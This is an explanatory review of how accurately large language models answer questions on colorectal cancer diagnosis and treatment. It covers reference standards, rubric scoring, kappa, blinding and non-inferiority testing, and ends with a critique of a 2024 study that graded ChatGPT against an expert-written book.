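# How accurately large language models answer questions about colorectal cancer diagnosis and treatment

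## Colorectal cancer care and the questions put to language models

Colorectal cancer is cancer of the colon or rectum. It is the third most common cancer worldwide, with an estimated 1.93 million new cases and 903,859 deaths in 2022, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Colon Cancer Treatment (PDQ®)*, a US government reference for health professionals. Large language models (LLMs), which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Since 2023, researchers have asked these models questions about colorectal cancer and graded the answers against a guideline, an expert text or the decision of a hospital's specialists. Tian, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Care and Clinical Decision Support*, found 37 studies of LLMs in this disease published by April 2026.

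Some questions about colorectal cancer come from people who wonder whether a stool test can replace a colonoscopy, and others come from oncologists choosing a drug for a tumour that has spread to the liver. A model can answer one kind well and the other badly, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which questions the model was asked.

### One patient's path

A 60-year-old woman with no symptoms first has to decide whether to be screened. Screening is effective because colorectal tumours grow slowly and doctors can remove growths before they become cancer. *A Guideline-Concordant Chatbot Framework for Structured Colorectal Cancer Screening* cites community surveys in which only about 13% to 55% of people followed screening advice, with misconceptions, fear and embarrassment among the reasons for not following it. A chatbot that answers questions at home might help with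 some of these barriers.

The right answer to a question about colorectal cancer depends on where the patient lives. *Potential Use of AI Chatbots by Patients With Bowel Tumors* summarises a test in which Zeng and colleagues had ChatGPT-4.5 give advice on 54 invented cases and judged the advice separately for Canada, Italy, Romania and the United Kingdom. Italy and Romania had no detailed guidelines on managing polyps, the growths from which most colorectal cancers develop.

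Our patient opts for a colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the colon. Beforehand she needs to know what she may eat and how to empty her bowel. Wrong advice can be harmful, and Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, assessed harmfulness as well as correctness. During the examination the doctor judges by eye whether a growth is an adenoma, the kind of polyp that can turn malignant. Osorio-Euan, Lopez Garcia and Escandon Espinoza (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of ChatGPT Model 5.1 in the Optical Characterization*, tested a chatbot on this judgement for 93 growths, using the laboratory finding as the standard. If the doctor finds and removes only polyps, the patient then needs to know when to come back. The recommended surveillance interval depends mainly on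 the number, size and type of the polyps.

Suppose that one growth is a cancer. A pathologist examines the tissue and writes a report, often in free text, and someone has to turn it into a stage. The TNM system does this with three items:

- T is the depth of the tumour. A T1 tumour has reached the layer beneath the lining of the bowel, T2 the muscle of the wall, T3 the tissue beyond it, and T4 the outer covering or a neighbouring organ.
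- N is the spread to nearby lymph nodes. N1 usually means one to three nodes with cancer, N2 four or more.
- M records whether the cancer has reached distant organs.

Stage I and II colorectal cancers have not spread to the lymph nodes, stage III cancers have spread to nearby nodes, and stage IV cancers have spread to distant parts of the body. A pathologist who examines too few nodes can miss stage III cancer, so US experts recommend examining at least 12.

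A tumour board, a meeting of surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and others, then decides on treatment. Surgery is the first treatment for colon cancer that has not spread to distant organs, and it cures about half of all colon cancer patients. Patients with stage III disease usually then have chemotherapy to lower the risk of recurrence. The case for chemotherapy is weaker in stage II. Pooled trials suggest that it raises overall survival by 2% to 4%, and the National Cancer Institute calls its value controversial.

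After treatment, patients have check-ups that include colonoscopy, scans and a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that many of these tumours release. How often these should happen is not fully settled. The National Cancer Institute's text on colon cancer reports that no large randomised trial has shown longer survival from standard monitoring. Its companion text, *Rectal Cancer Treatment (PDQ®)*, cites two trials and a meta-analysis in which patients with intensive follow-up lived longer, and adds that US and European societies recommend different schedules. A model's answer about follow-up can therefore match one schedule and conflict with another.

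### Why rectal cancer takes a different route

The rectum lies deep in the bony pelvis, where surgeons have little room to work. Removing a tumour with a wide rim of healthy tissue is harder there than in the colon, and rectal cancer returns more often at the original site.

The mesorectum is a sleeve of fat around the rectum that contains lymph nodes. Except when treating some early tumours, the surgeon removes it with the rectum in an operation called mesorectal excision. The pathologist then measures the circumferential resection margin, the distance in millimetres from the deepest point of the tumour to the nearest outer edge of the removed tissue. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan before the operation helps predict whether the surgeon can achieve a clear margin.

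Doctors usually treat stage II and III rectal cancer with radiotherapy and chemotherapy together before they operate. The treatment shrinks the tumour, improves local control and makes the patient more likely to keep a working anal sphincter. Some patients at lower risk can have chemotherapy without radiation. For tumours that are low in the rectum or at higher risk of recurrence, specialists now favour total neoadjuvant therapy, in which patients receive radiotherapy and the whole course of chemotherapy before surgery. If the tumour vanishes under treatment, doctors can observe the patient closely instead of operating. Radiotherapy has no standard role after curative surgery for colon cancer.

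A question such as "stage III, what next?" is incomplete because it doesn't specify whether the tumour is in the colon or the rectum. A model that answers with surgery followed by chemotherapy, the standard treatment for colon cancer, leaves out the treatment that a rectal tumour usually needs before surgery.

### Drug regimens and biomarkers

Two drug combinations, FOLFOX and CAPOX, recur throughout the studies. FOLFOX consists of fluorouracil (5-FU), oxaliplatin, and leucovorin, which strengthens the effect of 5-FU. In a common version, the patient receives infusions every two weeks and wears a pump that delivers 5-FU over 46 hours. CAPOX replaces the 5-FU and leucovorin with capecitabine, a related drug in tablet form that the patient typically takes twice a day for two weeks out of three. CAPOX is also called CapeOx or XELOX, so anyone marking answers has to treat the three names as equivalent.

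The best length of treatment is also debatable. After surgery for stage III colon cancer, patients take one of these combinations for three or six months. Six months worked better in patients with T4 or N2 tumours, but longer treatment with oxaliplatin causes more nerve damage. The National Cancer Institute leaves patients and doctors to weigh the benefit against this risk.

Once the cancer has spread, the choice of drugs depends on biomarkers, features of the tumour that a laboratory can test. Cetuximab and panitumumab are antibodies that block EGFR, a receptor on the cell surface that passes on growth signals. A mutation in the RAS family of genes, of which KRAS matters most here, switches on the signal downstream of the receptor, so blocking EGFR no longer helps and may do harm. In the PRIME trial, patients with KRAS-mutated tumours went a median of 7.3 months before the disease progressed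 on panitumumab with FOLFOX, and 8.8 months on FOLFOX alone. A mutation in BRAF, which is part of the same signalling pathway, makes an EGFR antibody alone less likely to help, but allows treatment with drugs that target BRAF itself.

The third biomarker is mismatch-repair deficiency, a tumour's inability to correct certain copying errors in its DNA. It is also called MSI-high, after its laboratory sign, high microsatellite instability. Only 5% to 10% of rectal cancers have it. These tumours respond poorly to chemotherapy, but immune checkpoint inhibitors, which release the body's own immune response, shrink 30% to 60% of metastatic ones. In a small trial of one such drug, dostarlimab, the tumour disappeared in all 12 patients with locally advanced rectal cancer. The National Cancer Institute still wants more patients and longer follow-up before the treatment becomes standard.

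Biomarkers narrow the choice of treatment but do not always settle it. A patient whose tumour has no KRAS mutation can start with chemotherapy plus either cetuximab or bevacizumab, an antibody against the growth of blood vessels. In a trial of 2,334 such patients, median survival was 29.9 months with cetuximab and 29.0 months with bevacizumab, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A smaller trial favoured cetuximab, but the institute considers neither drug clearly better.

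### Four kinds of question

Tian and colleagues sort the 37 studies by clinical purpose. Their table lists 12 as knowledge questions, eight as treatment decisions, seven as aids to diagnosis and five as extraction of information from reports; the other five deal with research, prediction and nursing. This separates similar tasks. Studies of surveillance intervals, for example, appear under three of the headings, although the model's task is much the same in each. It is more useful to sort questions by what a model must do to answer them.

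The simplest questions test recall of a fact, such as whether CEA is a good screening test. It isn't, because it misses many cancers and raises many false alarms. Such answers are easy to mark when experts agree, but sometimes they don't. An estimated 1% to 2% of people carry gene variants that slow the breakdown of 5-FU and capecitabine, and for some of them an ordinary dose can be fatal. In *Stage III Colon Cancer*, the patient organisation Fight Colorectal Cancer says every patient should be tested before taking either drug, but the National Cancer Institute calls routine testing controversial. A chatbot that simply said every patient should be tested would be correct by the first source but too confident by the second.

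An explanation for a patient must be true, cover what matters, and make sense to a frightened person without medical training. Many wordings can be right, so researchers generally ask doctors or patients to rate the replies.

To apply a guideline to a described case, a model must pick out the relevant details and find the rule that fits them. For example, it might be asked when the next colonoscopy is due for a patient with two small adenomas and no family history. Such a question usually has one correct answer under a particular edition of a particular guideline. A model that can state the rule correctly can still get the case wrong, for instance by overlooking a line in the pathology report.

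Questions are hardest when a fact is missing or several treatments are defensible. For a missing fact, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, give the example of a patient with metastatic disease and unknown RAS and BRAF status. The right response is to ask for the test, and recommending cetuximab without it is a guess, even if the treatment works. For competing treatments, they give the choice between FOLFOX and CAPOX in stage III colon cancer, which they would base on the patient's other illnesses, tolerance of oxaliplatin and preferred length of treatment. Oxaliplatin tolerance can hardly decide much, since both regimens contain the drug. Two competent oncologists could easily choose differently, in which case the model's score depends on which of them wrote the answer key.

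Reported accuracy also depends on how detailed an answer must be to count as correct. A study that accepts "chemotherapy" will report higher accuracy than one that requires "CAPOX for three months", because the general answer is easier to get right.

### How a model produces an answer

An LLM on its own generates text by prediction, without looking anything up. It divides the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, calculates how probable each possible next token is, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come from patterns in the training text, so the model will probably state a well-known rule correctly if it appears in thousands of documents, but it may get a rare exception wrong in equally fluent prose. Researchers call such inventions hallucinations. Selection usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different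 answers. Zhang and colleagues reduced this variation by setting the "temperature", which controls the randomness, to zero.

A model's training also stops at some date, while medicine keeps changing. Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *An agentic generative large language model for treatment planning of colorectal cancer* that the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), whose guidelines many of the studies use as their standard, issued 241 updates to its 88 guidelines in 2024.

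Researchers can make a correct answer more likely by changing the prompt. They can include a few worked examples, which is called few-shot prompting, or none, which is called zero-shot. They can also ask for step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The model uses the steps it has already written to generate the next one, which helps when a conclusion depends on several others, as when tumour depth and node count determine the stage and the stage determines the treatment. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini work this way by default. These methods don't supply facts that the model lacks.

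In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program fetches passages from a source such as a guideline and adds them to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. In the system that Lyu and colleagues built, the model decides when to search. When it finds a gap in its information while working through a case, it writes a query, pauses while the software inserts the best-matching NCCN passages, and then continues. A passage can be correct but meant for another patient, so the team labelled each one with the type of cancer, the stage group, any metastases and the mismatch-repair status.

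These choices make studies hard to compare. Tian and colleagues report that accuracy on the same colorectal questions varies markedly with the prompting method, but five of the 37 studies they reviewed did not describe their prompting.

### Which models the studies tested

Of the 37 studies in the review, 31 tested at least one OpenAI model. The table lists the main general-purpose models by the year the results appeared.

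| Year of publication | Models tested on colorectal cancer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Tian and colleagues |
| 2024 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot, Google Bard, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 | Tian and colleagues |
| 2025 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, Bard, Claude 3.5, DeepSeek | Tian and colleagues |
| 2026 | GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen | Tian and colleagues |
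| 2026 | ChatGPT 5.1 | Osorio-Euan and colleagues |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and six others | Zhang and colleagues |

A paper's publication date does not reliably show how old the tested model is. Two of the studies from 2025 tested GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT in 2022. Even in 2026, Lyu and colleagues compared their system with Llama 3.1 and 3.3, open models from 2024. Results for models released before 2025 are now of historical interest, and a poor score from one of those models is weak evidence about any chatbot a patient would use today.

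Zhang and colleagues evaluated nine general models released between June 2025 and April 2026, the most recent to be tested on colorectal cancer questions. The newest was GPT-5.5, released in April. By December 2026, the strongest public models were OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. No colorectal study of GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4 appears to have been published by then, so their accuracy on these questions is unknown.

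## How an expert standard is set and scored

A model's score depends on the reference standard, which is the answer or decision researchers compare its replies with. A perfect score means something different for each kind of standard, and any kind can be wrong.

### Written answers and guidelines

One method is to split an expert's written answer into points. An answer about preparing for a colonoscopy might yield one point for the low-fibre diet, one for the timing of the laxative and one for blood thinners. Markers count how many of these points the model's answer covers, which gives its comprehensiveness, and how many of its statements are correct. Peng and colleagues scored ChatGPT's answers to 131 questions this way in 2024. A perfect score means the model covered everything the expert included. The model gets no credit for a correct point the expert left out, and it can lose marks for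 current advice if the expert's text is old.

A guideline can also serve as the answer key. A perfect score then means that the model followed one edition of one guideline in every case. *Navigating the Terrain of Post‐Polypectomy Surveillance* compares four guidelines, which differ on what should happen after a doctor removes three adenomas, each smaller than 10 mm. The US guideline recommends another colonoscopy after three to five years, and the Asia-Pacific one after three. The European guideline recommends a return to routine screening or a colonoscopy after ten years, and the British one recommends only routine screening. The answer "three years" would therefore be marked correct under the US guideline but wrong under the British one.

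Researchers can base the standard on a guideline named in advance. In *Development and Evaluation of a Surveillance System for Follow-Up After Colorectal Polypectomy*, an endoscopist with more than ten years' experience applied five guidelines, from the US, Japan, Europe, the UK and China, to patients' reports. The standard was one person's reading of the guidelines, so any mistake they made would have been treated as the correct answer.

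Guidelines also change, and doctors take time to adopt the changes. *Appropriateness of recommendations for surveillance colonoscopy after polypectomy* (Idouchi, Gregoski and Rockey, 2024) checked what endoscopists at a US university hospital advised after first screening colonoscopies. Their advice matched the 2012 US guidelines in 86% of examinations between 2012 and 2020, but matched the new guidelines in 71% of those after 2020. A model trained mostly on older text could also follow outdated guidelines. On old cases, a model may instead recommend a drug that was not yet available. *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* gave each model the guidelines from the year of the patient's diagnosis.

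Even current guidelines are often based on expert opinion. According to *Levels of evidence and grades of recommendation*, about 30% of recommendations in the current European Society for Medical Oncology guidelines rest on the highest level of evidence, and 47% of those for rectal cancer do. *Levels of Evidence for Radiation Therapy Recommendations* reports that only 9.7% of the radiotherapy recommendations in the 2020 NCCN guidelines are in the top category. Another 81% are in category 2A, which NCCN uses where the evidence is weaker but its panel agrees. A model's answer can therefore depart from a guideline without contradicting a trial.

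### Ratings and human test-takers

When a panel rates each reply, usually from 1 to 5, a perfect score means the raters had no objections. They may have missed an error in fluent prose, or they may follow the same outdated practice that the model recommends.

Ratings also tend to cluster near the top of the scale. Popescu, Jidveian-Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Treatment Recommendations in Newly Diagnosed Lung Cancer*, asked four chatbots to recommend treatment for 27 patients in Bucharest. Two specialists rated these recommendations and the treatment each patient had actually received. The first reviewer's averages ran from 4.37 to 4.52 out of 5, and nothing from any source scored below 3. With so little spread, the ratings could hardly distinguish good advice from excellent advice.

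In other studies clinicians sit the same test as the model, though someone still has to write the answer key. A model that matches their score has done as well as those clinicians under those conditions, so it matters how experienced they were, how long they had and whether they could look things up. *MedRealMM* (2026), a test built from Chinese online consultations, includes the doctors' original replies. Doctors who answered with more deliberation did better, so the paper treats the original replies as a realistic baseline and not as the best that doctors can do. A model that beats those replies may not beat the same doctors when they have half an hour and a guideline.

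### Tumour boards and the treatment given

When the reference is a tumour board's decision, the score is concordance, the share of cases in which the model recommends what the board chose. Full concordance means that the model agreed with that board, but another board might have decided otherwise. *Intersurgeon Variability in Local Treatment Planning* (Bond, Kuiper and colleagues, 2023) analysed the votes of a Dutch panel of experienced liver surgeons on whether colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver could be removed. At least three surgeons voted separately on each scan. They disagreed in 50% of 1,149 evaluations, and in 10% one surgeon considered the tumours removable while another considered them permanently inoperable. The surgeons proposed different plans for 77% of the 324 patients whom the panel judged operable.

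These were hard cases, since all the patients started with tumours that surgeons could not remove in one operation. Boards surely agree more often on a small tumour of the colon. But on cases like the Dutch ones, a model that matched the final decision 60% of the time might disagree with the panel no more often than the panel's members disagreed with each other.

Researchers can allow for this by accepting more than one answer. *Evaluating reasoning models for therapy recommendations in gastrointestinal stromal tumors* covers 65 patients with a different cancer of the digestive tract. DeepSeek-R1's replies matched the board in 53.8% of cases, and the same replies matched either the board or a guideline in 63.1%.

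Boards also overlook things. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a board discussed 17 patients as usual and then read the advice of two small models. In one case the board improved its decision because a model's advice included a follow-up examination that nobody had done. A study that scored only agreement with the board could have counted that advice as an error.

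The treatment a patient received is easier to find in the records than a tumor board's reasoning, but it is a worse guide to what doctors thought best. Kandemir, Roeper and colleagues (2025), in *Adherence to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations and Its Association with Survival*, followed 458 colorectal cancer patients at a German hospital. For 52 of them (11.4%), doctors did not carry out everything the board had recommended. The most common known reason was the patient's own preference, in 23 cases, and 16 of those patients had refused chemotherapy. A model scored against treatment records would be marked wrong for agreeing with the board about these 16 patients, so a perfect score would require it to predict refusals as well as choose treatments.

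The record can also contain a poor decision. In the Bucharest study, the only recommendation that both reviewers flagged as potentially unsafe was a treatment that doctors had given.

### Rubrics written for each question

A rubric is a marking scheme for a single question, with points for each thing a good reply should contain. *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) has a rubric for each of 282 questions that patients and relatives asked the helpline of the Pancreatic Cancer Action Network, a US charity. Oncology fellows, who are qualified doctors training as cancer specialists, wrote the rubrics, which contain a total of 3,130 criteria.

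Two fellows independently wrote a rubric for each question and could refer to sample replies from four models. Two other model runs then graded the same replies with each rubric. If their scores differed by more than 20 points out of 100, a model reworded the criteria. For example, one criterion was that high-dose vitamin C "has not been proven to improve outcomes". One grader gave a reply 10 points because it did not support vitamin C, and the other gave it none because it did not mention the lack of proof. The new wording required replies to state explicitly that vitamin C was unproven. The team also checked that larger models generally scored at least as well as smaller ones from the same family. A model then merged the two fellows' lists, and a third fellow chose the final criteria and points.

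Each criterion earns all its points or none, and some carry penalties for errors. The final score is

score = (points earned − points deducted) / maximum points × 100.

A reply's score depends heavily on how the rubric weights its criteria. The published rubric on combining vitamin C with chemotherapy has a maximum of 44 points. A reply gets 10 points for advising the patient to ask an oncologist and 10 for noting that NCCN does not recommend vitamin C, so it can reach 45% without describing any trials, although the question was whether trials existed. The NCCN criterion names the second edition of 2025, so someone will have to check it whenever the guideline changes.

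A reply gets a perfect score if it contains everything the fellows listed and makes none of the errors they foresaw, but it can still contain other errors. Zhao and colleagues therefore split the replies into single claims and counted a claim as false only if both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged it false. Among the 22 models, all from 2024 or 2025, OpenAI's o3 had the highest rubric score, 82.3%, but made factual errors more often than OpenAI's other models. GPT-4o made at least one factual error in 6.0% of its replies, and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B did so in 53.8%.

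Experts' time is expensive, so the team also had GPT-5 write rubrics from the same instructions and sample replies. Scores averaged 17.9 points higher than with the fellows' rubrics, and the top model, Grok-4, reached 95.2%. Of the 22 models, 18 moved by at most one place in the ranking. The AI-written rubrics could thus be used to rank the models, but they made all of them look closer to perfect. GPT-5 also graded the answers and was one of the models tested, so a blind spot of its own could have affected the rubrics, the answers and the grades.

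Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, are more optimistic about AI-written rubrics. They compared rubrics written by clinicians with rubrics written by o3 for 823 cases in which software had written notes about a consultation. For later versions of the software, rankings from the AI-written rubrics agreed with a clinician's slightly better than two clinicians' rankings agreed with each other, but for the first four versions the clinicians agreed better with each other. Part of the change arose because median scores rose from about 84% to 95%, which left few differences to rank. The lead researchers work for the company that makes the software. Their result supports using AI-written rubrics to compare versions of a product, but it doesn't settle whether such rubrics can be used to judge a cancer treatment.

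### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who both choose surgery for most patients will often agree by chance. Suppose a tumour board chooses surgery in 70 of 100 cases, a model chooses it in 80, and they agree on 80 cases. Then both must choose surgery in 65 cases and neither in 15, while the board alone chooses it in 5 and the model alone in 15.

| | Model: surgery | Model: no surgery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
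| Board: surgery | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| Board: no surgery | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck with the formula

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here pₒ is 0.80. If the two chose independently, both would choose surgery in 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 of cases and both would reject it in 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, so pₑ is 0.62. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.47, which researchers usually call moderate. A program that recommended surgery for everybody would agree with the board in 70% of cases and have a kappa of zero.

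Neither percent agreement nor kappa shows which way the errors go. In the example, the model would recommend surgery for half of the 30 patients for whom the board had decided against it.

The correction also makes kappa hard to interpret when nearly all the answers fall into one category. Popescu and colleagues' two reviewers scored 93.3% of the recommendations within one point of each other, yet their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for close scores, was 0.26. Both gave almost every recommendation a high score, and the highest weighted kappa possible with their distribution of scores was 0.52. Because raters who mostly agree can still have a low kappa, a study should also report raw agreement.

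Broad categories, by contrast, can hide disagreement about the details of treatment. In *Evaluating Treatment Plan Modifications from Surgeons’ Initial Recommendations to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board*, surgeons and their board agreed closely on whether to aim for a cure or only for relief (kappa 0.89). Yet the board replaced the surgeon's plan entirely in 25% of the 216 cases and added to it in another 38%. One model in the head and neck study matched that study's board on the aim of treatment in 94% of cases but on the first-choice treatment in only 35%.

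### When the experts disagree

Experts disagree even about simple marking decisions. The *PanCanBench* instructions require criteria clear enough for a premedical student to apply, but two oncology fellows who marked 424 criteria reached a kappa of only 0.518. GPT-5's average kappa with the fellows was 0.528, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians marked models' answers as correct or not. They agreed on 80% to 89% of the answers, depending on the model, with kappas between 0.56 and 0.66.

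*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined why physicians disagree when marking replies in HealthBench, OpenAI's large medical test. The physicians decide whether a reply meets a criterion, and they split in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Most of the variation in their marks was specific to the particular case. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of it, and dropping the votes of the seven most unusual markers barely changed the disagreement. Physicians disagreed mainly about replies that were neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

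Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that raters disagreed, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. This suggests that a colorectal study should specify the tumour's site, stage and biomarkers before recruiting more raters, though unclear questions explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Researchers who need a single mark usually take a majority vote or let the raters discuss the case. Both methods hide disagreement unless the study also reports how often it occurred.

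### Blinding

Blinded raters don't know who wrote the answers they are scoring, so a bias for or against chatbots is less likely to affect their scores. In *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)*, two oncologists who had not attended the tumour board rated the board's recommendations and ChatGPT-5's without knowing which were which.

Reviewers can still tell chatbots' recommendations from doctors' after the names are removed, because chatbots have a recognisable style and often write more. Popescu and colleagues therefore put all recommendations under the same seven headings and shuffled their order. Clinic notes don't normally contain some of these items, such as acceptable alternatives and the main concern, so a senior oncologist wrote them for the study, after the models had answered, to complete the real treatment recommendations. The first reviewer was a co-author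 married to the corresponding author, which the paper discloses, and both reviewers knew that exactly one of the five recommendations for each patient was real. The second reviewer was more lenient, but neither found a clear difference between the sources.

The people who set the standard also need to be blinded to the model's answers. If a board reads the model's advice before deciding, the advice can influence its decision and raise its agreement with the model. The head and neck board avoided this by deciding first. The fellows in *PanCanBench* saw sample replies from four models while they wrote their rubrics, and three of those models (Grok-4, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B) were later among those ranked. The replies may have led the fellows to include criteria that those models already met.

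### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

Studies often report that a model's score did not differ significantly from the experts'. This means the data are consistent with no difference, but they may also be consistent with a large one.

If experts answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and a model answers 70 of another 100 equally hard questions, the difference is not significant by the usual test (p is about 0.10). But the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 22 percentage points worse than the experts to 2 points better. Smaller studies are more likely to produce such a result. Popescu and colleagues found no significant difference between the chatbots and the real treatments (p = 0.74) and rightly warn that 27 cases cannot establish equivalence.

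To show that a model is good enough, researchers must state beforehand the largest difference they would tolerate, called the margin. In a non-inferiority test, the model passes if the confidence interval excludes shortfalls of that size or larger. With a margin of 5 points, the model in the example fails. If it had answered 79% of 2,000 questions correctly and the experts 80% of another 2,000, the interval would run from about 3.5 points worse to 1.5 points better, and it would pass. An equivalence test limits the difference in both directions. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the common procedure, two one-sided tests, and recommends basing the limits on the smallest difference that would matter.

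How large a difference matters is a clinical judgement. *A prospective single-masked, non-inferiority, parallel-group randomized controlled trial*, the protocol for a trial of a ChatGPT-based chatbot that helps patients prepare for colonoscopy, sets the margin, the largest shortfall it will accept, at 1.1 points on a nine-point scale of how clean the bowel is. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, blinded clinicians counted the diagnoses and orders that they disagreed with or found missing, and the margin was one per consultation. This count gives an unnecessary blood test the same weight as a missed cancer, so a model could pass while making worse mistakes than the doctors.

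### Risk of bias in the colorectal studies

Tian and colleagues checked the 37 colorectal studies in their review for design flaws that could bias the results. They rated the risk of bias as low in 10 studies, moderate in 14, unclear in 7 and high or serious in 6. A low rating means that they found few weaknesses in how the researchers chose cases, measured results and analysed them, but the answer key could still be wrong.

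The most common weakness the reviewers found was outcome measurement, which was a problem in 20 studies. Many of these relied on people's judgement of a reply, and blinded assessment was often missing. Patient selection was a problem in 10 studies. Some did not report how they had sampled their cases, and others may have excluded cases inappropriately. Excluding patients with incomplete reports, for example, removes the cases that test whether a model can detect missing information. The reviewers judged the overall certainty of the evidence to be moderate to low.

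The reviewers did not combine the results into one average accuracy in a meta-analysis, and gave four reasons. The tasks differed too much for an average to be meaningful, and too many studies had a moderate or higher risk of bias. The studies also measured success in ways that the reviewers could not convert to a common scale. Finally, every subgroup had fewer than five studies with a comparable task, type of input and reference standard.

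## Answers graded against an expert-written book

Peng, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI in medicine*, compared ChatGPT's answers with a book in which Chinese specialists answer patients' questions about colorectal cancer. The team ran the test in January 2023, when ChatGPT used GPT-3.5, so the results are out of date. The study is still worth examining because the team published the score of every reply, and those scores don't support some of the paper's conclusions.

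### The book and the markers

The book, *Colorectal Cancer: Your Questions Answered*, was published in 2019. Specialists in Nanjing collected 152 questions from health workers, patients and families and wrote the answers. Peng and colleagues left out the sections on psychology and traditional Chinese medicine and kept 131 questions. These cover basic information, surgery, internal medicine (chiefly drug treatment), radiotherapy, interventional therapy (scan-guided procedures through needles or thin tubes), care of a stoma (an opening in the abdomen through which stool leaves the body), venous care and pain control.

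GPT-3.5 had learned from far more English than Chinese text, so senior physicians translated the questions into English to get its best performance. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well it would have answered a patient in Nanjing who asked in Chinese. The book's questions are also general. The team points out that real patients ask about their own cases, such as whether their blood results are normal, which nobody can answer without their records.

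The researchers asked ChatGPT each question in a new chat, then pressed the button that generates a second reply. They split each of the book's answers into a list of points. Two physicians from the relevant field scored both replies against the list, and a third joined them if their scores differed by two or more. The physicians could see the book's answer and knew that ChatGPT had written both replies, but they did not know which reply came first. The researchers acknowledge that prejudice against AI could have lowered the scores.

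Two further details affect how far the marking can be trusted. According to the methods, each score is the average of two physicians' marks, which should produce some half points, but the published scores for all 262 replies are whole numbers. Either the physicians almost never differed by a single point, or they settled their differences in a way the paper doesn't describe. The paper gives no kappa or other measure of their agreement. Also, the reference list credits the book to Y. Gu and Y. Sun, and two of the paper's authors are Yanhong Gu and Yueming Sun. If these are the same people, the team was comparing ChatGPT with its own members' work.

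### The scoring rule

The markers gave each reply one mark for comprehensiveness and one for accuracy, both starting at the number of points in the book's answer. They took one off the comprehensiveness mark for each point the reply left out. They took one off the accuracy mark for each false, misleading or irrelevant statement, stopping at zero. The team then divided each mark by the starting number and averaged the two results.

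One of the questions on basic information has six points in the book's answer. ChatGPT's reply left out two of them and contained one wrong element:

comprehensiveness = (6 − 2) / 6 = 0.67

accuracy = (6 − 1) / 6 = 0.83

overall score = (0.67 + 0.83) / 2 = 0.75

The second reply got the same marks, so the question's final score, the mean of the two replies, was also 0.75. If n is the number of points in the book's answer, m the number missing and w the number of wrong elements, the rule comes down to

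overall score = 1 − (m + w) / 2n,

as long as w is no larger than n.

The formula deducts the same amount for a missing fact as for a false one. A reply that omits a low-fibre diet loses as much as one that tells the patient to keep taking a blood thinner when she should stop. The deduction is smaller when the book's answer contains more points. One error takes a quarter off the score when the book makes two points, but only a twentieth when it makes ten.

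The markers did not count the model's statements, so "accuracy" here does not measure the share that were correct. A short, cautious reply can easily get full marks for accuracy. In one surgical question, ChatGPT's first reply covered one of the book's five points and contained no errors, so it scored 0.2 for comprehensiveness, 1 for accuracy and 0.6 overall. A blank reply would score 0.5 overall, because it would contain no errors either. Only replies with errors can score below 0.5, so an overall score of 0.9 is less impressive than it looks.

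Later marking schemes treat omissions differently. In *HealMed*, a multilingual medical benchmark, a reply can earn the top mark for completeness without every detail of the reference answer, as long as the missing details aren't needed to answer the question. Peng and colleagues' rule would be too strict by that standard. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that simple counts are too lenient on dangerous gaps. It cites work by Ismail and colleagues in which models covered most of the administrative and communication points but often left out emergency referrals or warnings about unsuitable treatments. The review proposes capping the score of any reply that lacks a safety-critical point, however much else it covers, and Peng and colleagues' rule would be too lax by that standard.

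### Overall results

Averaged over all the questions, ChatGPT scored 0.97 for accuracy, 0.85 for comprehensiveness and 0.91 overall. A review of language models in digestive medicine, *Emerging applications of NLP and large language models in gastroenterology and hepatology*, reports the overall score as accuracy, listing "a mean accuracy score of 0.91" as the study's finding.

ChatGPT got full marks for both replies on 75 of the 131 questions. On each of the other 56, at least one reply left something out, and on 14 of those 56, at least one reply included something wrong.

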